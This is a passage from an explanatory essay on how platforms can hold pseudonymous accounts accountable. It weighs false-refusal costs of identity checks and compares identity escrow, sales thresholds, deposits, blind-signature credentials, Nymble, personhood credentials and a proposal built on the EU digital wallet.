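Suppose a platform checks a million accounts, and the check stops 90 percent of abusers but wrongly refuses 1 percent of honest users. The table shows how the result varies with the proportion of abusers.

| Abusers among the accounts | Abusers stopped | Honest users refused | Honest share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17 percent |
| 1 percent | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52 percent |
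| 0.1 percent | 900 | 9,990 | 92 percent |

If 1 percent of a platform's million users are abusers, an identity check that wrongly refuses only 1 percent of honest users can still refuse more honest people than abusers. When most abusers use straw accounts and the check stops only 30 percent of abusers, it refuses 9,900 honest users and stops 3,000 abusers.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Assume, as in the earlier example, that each check costs $5 and each of the 10,000 abusers does $1,000 of harm. The checks would cost $5 million and prevent $9 million of harm by stopping 9,000 abusers. The $4 million net benefit disappears if the 9,900 wrongly refused users lose more than about $404 each on average. A refused author who had been earning $125 a month would lose that much in just over three months.

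A good appeals process would reduce these losses considerably. If it restores 80 percent of these users' accounts after a month, those users lose $990,000 in total. The other 1,980 would then have to lose more than about $1,500 each, or a year's income, to cancel the benefit. But an appeal that requires more documents also puts users at risk of having those documents leaked, as Discord's breach showed.

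Checking fewer people helps even more. Suppose the platform's software flags 20,000 accounts that include half of the abusers. Checking only those costs $100,000, stops 4,500 abusers and wrongly refuses 150 people. This prevents half as much harm as checking everyone, but the benefit after paying for the checks rises from $4 million to $4.4 million, and 9,750 fewer people are wrongly refused. This requires software accurate enough that a quarter of the accounts it flags belong to abusers. It may also wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as relatives who share a laptop or writers who use a VPN for safety.

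These figures exclude people who never apply. If one honest user in 100 would rather leave than upload a passport, a universal check loses another 9,900 people, and the platform's records won't show why. The figures also exclude the harm to users whose identifying details are exposed. A platform can reverse a suspension, but it can't undo the harm once a stalker has learned a user's address.

### What untraceable operators cost their victims

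Leaving operators untraceable also harms people, often small creators. In August 2023, Jane Friedman, who reports on publishing, found several books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and that were probably AI-generated. Amazon at first asked whether she had trademarked her name, and removed the books after she complained publicly. An author with fewer readers might have waited much longer. Samantha Shokin and Murphy Campbell also had to spend time and effort on a problem that someone else had created.

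Victims often have to identify themselves while the operator stays hidden. A creator who contests a copyright removal on YouTube must normally provide a legal name and address, which YouTube passes on to whoever made the claim. A musician who uses a stage name might have to tell a company like Media Nov where she lives. Stricter checks on people who file claims would protect some anonymous creators from exposure.

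This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes anonymity harms no one. It is a weaker argument for checking everybody, because victims benefit only if a check leads to the real operator and someone then acts on the result. The harms also differ in severity. A knockoff may cost an illustrator several months' income, which is serious, but the woman in the new flat could be killed if she is exposed.

Victims have the strongest case for identifying accounts that collect substantial income or can take down other people's work. Unlike a first-time novelist, someone who gets 100 of other people's videos removed from YouTube has used considerable power over strangers, and has a weak claim to withhold their identity from YouTube.

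## Ways to hold a pseudonym accountable without publishing a name

A traceable pseudonym hides its holder's name from the public, and some designs hide it from the platform too. The options differ in who can learn the name and what it takes to reveal it, and some create no record of a name. This section applies each option to the same three people: the schoolteacher who writes erotic novels under a pen name; a fraudster who sells knockoffs through 200 straw accounts, each opened by a different person like Maya; and a dissident who writes about corruption in a country whose government issues the identity documents and runs the system that checks them.

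### A name that only the platform keeps

Traceable pseudonyms like those on Amazon are the most common arrangement. They suit the novelist because an angry parent at her school would need a credible legal claim to unmask her, though a hack of the platform could still expose her.

The fraudster loses little. A victim who got court orders would receive 200 names, none of them the fraudster's, and would have to question those people one by one.

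Nearly every platform that pays its users has adopted some version of this arrangement. It is dangerous for the dissident if the platform has staff or money in his country, because the government can order the platform to hand over his name, and that country's own courts will decide whether the order is lawful.

### A name that somebody else keeps

In identity escrow, a separate party holds the name. *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) introduced the idea and gave cryptographic methods for it. The novelist would first register with an escrow agent, perhaps a notary. When she opened an account, she would give the platform data from which only the agent could work out her name. The platform could check that the agent would be able to do this. The agent would not be involved again until someone needed to know who she was.

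Hackers would then have to break into both the platform and the escrow agent to link a name to an account. But a bookshop that pays her also needs her tax and bank details, so escrow would protect her better on a site that doesn't pay its authors. Escrow adds no protection against the fraudster, because the agent would be holding Maya's name.

The dissident's safety depends on who the agent is. An agent outside his government's reach could protect him, and designers can split the power to reveal a name among organisations in several countries, so that no single government can force its disclosure. If his own government insists on being the agent, he is worse off than before, because it no longer has to ask the platform for his name.

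No large marketplace or publishing platform appears to use the cryptographic version. A looser version is common for domain names, where a privacy service puts its own contact details in the public register and keeps the customer's on file.

### Checks that start above a threshold

A platform can choose to identify only accounts that pass a set level of sales, audience or model use. With a sales threshold of $5,000 a year, like the INFORM Act's, a novelist who earns $1,500 a year would not have to prove her identity.

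Like the business with 20 accounts, the fraudster could stay below the threshold by earning $1,500 on each of the 200 accounts. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 would catch the fraudster, but also the novelist. Adding up the sales of accounts that share a device or a bank account would work better, because any four of the fraudster's accounts would together pass $5,000.

A sales threshold doesn't affect a dissident who gives his essays away, whereas an audience threshold would identify him just as people began to read him. In October 2023, Weibo and other large Chinese platforms said commentators with more than 500,000 followers would have to display their real names. Under a narrower policy announced in 2020, Facebook asks for ID when posts spread rapidly in the United States from an account with a history of inauthentic behaviour, and limits the posts' reach if the owner refuses.

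Model use is also a poor trigger for an identity check, because most of the people it identified would probably be programmers. Coral Hart's 200 novels a year come to about 2 million tokens a month, so a check at 1 million would catch her and spare someone who has a chatbot revise one manuscript. But a programmer working with AI agents can use 1 million tokens in a day. The United States has sales thresholds in force and some social networks have audience thresholds, but no major model provider appears to have announced an identity check based on volume alone.

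### Deposits that abusers lose

A refundable deposit can deter someone whose name nobody knows. In the earlier break-even example, a replacement account left the operator $300 ahead. A $300 deposit, lost whenever the platform closes an account for abuse, would wipe out that profit. If the platform can prove abuse only half the time, the deposit has to be $600. The fraudster would then need $120,000 to open 200 accounts and would keep losing deposits as the platform closed them.

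The novelist would get her $600 back, but at 10 percent interest, leaving it with the platform costs her $60 a year, and a novel might earn only $30. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) object in *Personhood credentials* that payment barriers hit poorer users hardest, as Friedman and Resnick did about entry fees.

A platform could build up the deposit from earnings instead. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that Idena, a blockchain network that tries to limit each person to one account, locks away 20 percent of what each account earns. Nobody has to pay in advance, but a new account has almost nothing to lose. At that rate, an account earning $125 a month would take two years to build up a $600 deposit.

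The dissident could pay a deposit without giving his name, though a bank transfer might reveal his identity to his government. Officials could also file complaints to make him lose the money, so somebody has to judge what counts as abuse.

Unlike the other methods that keep the operator's name private, deposits can compensate a victim. A marketplace could pay the illustrator of the copied fox out of the shop's deposit. YouTube could also ask anyone who files a removal request for a deposit. If Media Nov had put up $500 with its claim against Samantha Shokin's video, YouTube could have paid her from that money without anyone having to sue in Dublin.

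Deposits are used mainly for businesses that have already identified themselves. Payment processors hold back part of risky merchants' revenue, and Alibaba's shopping site Tmall requires deposits from its merchants. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that AI agents trading in a market stake assets that the market can freeze after misconduct. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying collateral to agents' actions in advance. Both proposals would also make a human or corporate owner answerable.

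### Signing something without seeing it

An anonymous credential lets someone prove one fact, such as that they are an adult or don't yet have an account, without revealing who they are. Many such systems rely on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in 1982 for untraceable payments. The novelist could use an anonymous credential to prove she is a real person without giving her name.

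1. Her phone picks a random number to be the token and disguises it with a second, secret number.
2. An issuer checks her passport, signs the disguised number and notes that she has had her token.
3. Her phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. She gives the number and signature to a website. The site checks the signature and keeps a list of used numbers, so she can't spend the token there twice.

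Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, but the arithmetic also works with small ones. Suppose anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, but only the issuer knows that signing a number means raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder. The phone picks 5 as the token and 2 as the secret. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and sends that back. The phone divides 28 by its secret 2 and gets 14, the signature. The website cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the token, so the signature is valid. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise the token later, even if the website shows it to the issuer.

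Porcelli (2026) reports in *Clear Human Web* that Apple and the internet company Cloudflare already use signed tokens of this kind, called Privacy Pass, to spare people from solving puzzles. These tokens show that someone has solved a puzzle or has a genuine device, but they don't show that each token comes from a different person.

A single-use token also doesn't let a site recognise a returning user. A credential can do this if it contains a permanent secret. The novelist's phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym, using a calculation that nobody can reverse. She always gets the same pseudonym at that site and an unrelated one at each other site. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. If the site bans her and she tries again, she will have the same pseudonym, so the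 site can recognise her.

*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) outlines a system, only a concept, in which a ban could apply across services. A coordinator would publish lists of allowed and blocked credentials without seeing the identifiers that people use at each service, and users would prove that their identifier belongs to an allowed credential. Before a ban, someone would have to work out which credential to block.

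### Nymble and the one-day ban

*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that lets a website block one user of Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, without finding out who the user is. It was designed to help websites that were blocking all Tor users because vandals had used the network to deface sites such as Wikipedia.

Two organisations each hold part of the necessary information. The dissident connects directly to a pseudonym manager, which sees his internet address and gives him a pseudonym for the day but doesn't learn which site he wants to visit. He then shows the pseudonym, through Tor, to a nymble manager, which learns the site but not his address. The nymble manager gives him a ticket for each five-minute period of the day, 288 in all. The site can't tell that two tickets belong to the same person.

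If a user misbehaves, the site sends their ticket to the nymble manager and gets back a code that lets it recognise their later tickets. The site can then refuse them for the rest of the day, but it can't link their earlier visits to each other. Because a complaint exposes so little, the site can block people for any reason. Under identity escrow, a complaint can reveal a name, so someone must first judge whether the complaint is justified.

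This protects the dissident well unless his government runs both managers, in which case it can combine their records and see which sites he visits. It hardly affects the fraudster, who can get 200 pseudonyms from 200 internet addresses, a problem Tsang and colleagues say they don't solve. Tying pseudonyms to passports would make extra ones harder to get, but they expected Tor users to be reluctant to show a passport. A one-day ban also means little to someone selling books. Tsang and colleagues published working code that checks a ticket against 500 blocked users in under a millisecond, but no major site appears to have adopted it.

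### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for personhood credentials. First, an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and make holders periodically renew it or confirm that it is still theirs. Second, holders must get a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link these to each other or to a person, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The issuer could be a government or a private body, and could tell applicants apart by their documents or biometrics, or by having existing members vouch for them.

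The paper favours several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part. But this loosens the limit somewhat. If a platform accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can have up to four accounts, which is still far fewer than 200.

The novelist could show that she isn't a banned user returning under another name without creating a new record of who she is. The dissident gains less. His government might not be able to trace a credential it issued to him, but it could refuse to issue one, and readers might then distrust him for not having it. The government could also demand the records that services keep, which may include his internet address.

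The full design remains a proposal, and Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues were still developing its formal basis in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (2026). The largest similar system is World ID, which scans people's irises and, by its own count, has verified about 18 million people, according to Porcelli.

### Porcelli's proposal for the EU wallet

The European Union requires its members to offer residents a digital identity wallet, an app that stores official documents, by 24 December 2026. A Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline and expected a launch in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots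 to public rollout* (2026) reports that Romania has already launched its wallet.

Each wallet will hold an identity record that the state issues to one person. Porcelli proposes using these records to create a part of the web where a person vouches for every visitor. Once per period, the wallet gives an issuer a pseudonym and proof that its owner has a valid identity record. The issuer then blindly signs a fixed number of tokens. The owner's browser spends one token to open a session at a participating site, and unused tokens expire when the period ends.

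Website operators would get similar badges for their web addresses, up to a limit, so an operator with 200 AI-written sites might need other people to vouch for some of them. A badge would not reveal who vouched for a site or show that a person wrote its pages.

Porcelli's limit on how many visitors one person can pretend to be is

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ

Here N is the number of separate visitors one person can appear as on one site in one period, and each k is the number of tokens available from one of the m issuers the site accepts. If a site accepts two issuers that each give out 20 tokens, one person can appear as up to 40 visitors.

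The limit holds only if every issuer follows the rules and each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer. The current wallet design doesn't enforce the second condition, because users can hold several pseudonyms and delete old ones. Someone with five pseudonyms at each issuer could appear as 200 visitors.

Porcelli tests the proposal against seven adversaries. The table shows what each could do if the system started with current wallet designs.

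| Adversary | What it could learn or do |
|---|---|
| A curious site | Learn which issuer vouched for a visitor |
| Several sites working together | Link visits by internet address, but not by token |
| A site working with an issuer | Guess who a visitor is from the timing of token requests; admit machines or exceed the limit |
| The state | Learn who collects tokens, if it runs an issuer or gets its records, but not where they spend them |
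| Someone who rents out tokens | Sell as many visits as their own tokens allow |
| A program acting for a person | Use up that person's tokens |
| Someone watching the network | See which internet addresses contact an issuer or a site |

The proposal excludes people who have no wallet, including residents of countries outside the EU. The state can also revoke the dissident's identity record, which would cut him off once his current tokens expired. A site can't ban anyone for the rest of the period, because it can't tell which tokens come from the same person, and the issuer that limits the tokens never sees what people do with them.

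In the ideal version, each person would have one pseudonym per site, and the site could block it. That requires wallet features that have been proposed but not built. Nobody appears to have deployed either version.

### Banned, but not identified

A one-per-person credential can help a platform keep someone out, but a victim can't use it to identify that person. Suppose the shop selling mugs with the copied fox opened its marketplace account with a personhood credential. The marketplace can remove the mugs and block the owner's pseudonym, which stops the owner from opening another shop there with the same credential. But if the illustrator has lost $5,000 in sales, the credential doesn't help her find out whom to sue, because the marketplace never had the owner's name and the issuer can't tell which of its holders ran the shop. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this limit when discussing AI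 agents, noting that suing an agent's owner requires identifying the owner, which a personhood credential alone doesn't allow.

Limiting how many accounts an operator can have works best against abuse that depends on many accounts, but it does little about an operator with a few bestsellers on one account.

The operator of a shop that sells mugs has usually given a bank a name, so the illustrator may still learn whom to sue by tracing the payments. Identifying the operator is harder when no money changes hands, as with a false copyright claim or a network of deepfakes.

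Designers could put an escrowed name inside an anonymous credential. The illustrator could then ask a court to reveal the name, but so could the dissident's government. Cryptography can't limit disclosure to fair courts if an unfair court can give orders to whoever holds the key.

### Renting someone else's credential

The hardest objection to these credentials is that people can rent them out. The fraudster's 200 accounts already belong to 200 different people, so a limit of one account per person wouldn't close any of them.

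This happened at Idena, even though its test was demanding. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, at the same time worldwide. Bots created no fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, the period Ohlhaver and colleagues studied. The researchers believe that even exceptionally quick people could pass the test for only two or three accounts. Taking part was worth between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work.

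By May 2022, 23 entities nevertheless controlled at least about 40 percent of Idena accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 percent. Most were "puppeteers", who at best paid real people to pass the test and then ran their accounts. Idena's locked deposits had discouraged outright account sales, because a seller could later destroy the account by withdrawing the deposit. Puppeteers avoided that risk by paying the same people repeatedly.

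Idena rewarded people just for having an account, which probably made renting more common than it would be elsewhere. Two of the study's three authors hold Idena's currency and one founded the network, which gave them a reason to play the problem down rather than exaggerate it.

An AI content business could afford such rents. If the fraudster pays each person $14 every two weeks, 200 accounts cost about $6,000 a month and, at $125 each, bring in $25,000. A credential still limits how long the fraudster can use each person. If the platform closes each account after four months and never accepts the same credential again, the fraudster needs 600 new people a year.

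A platform that checks names can impose the same limit, and its records give victims a lead to Maya. If she uses an anonymous credential, nobody can find her. That privacy protects the dissident, but it also makes renting safer for Maya, so she has less reason to turn down the $100.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that the guarantees of systems such as World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. World ID has a face check to confirm that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled, but Maya can pass such a check whenever the fraudster pays her to. A version that does the matching in the cloud was still a draft at the end of October, according to *BioBind* (2026).

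Porcelli mentions two possible deterrents to renting out credentials, both still theoretical. One is a token that reveals its owner after more than a set number of uses in one place, which would expose owners who rent it out too often but not those who stay within the limit. The other would let anyone who rents a credential steal the secret behind it. If the same secret also protected Maya's medical records or savings, she would probably refuse to rent out her credential, but an honest person whose credential was stolen could lose their records or savings too.
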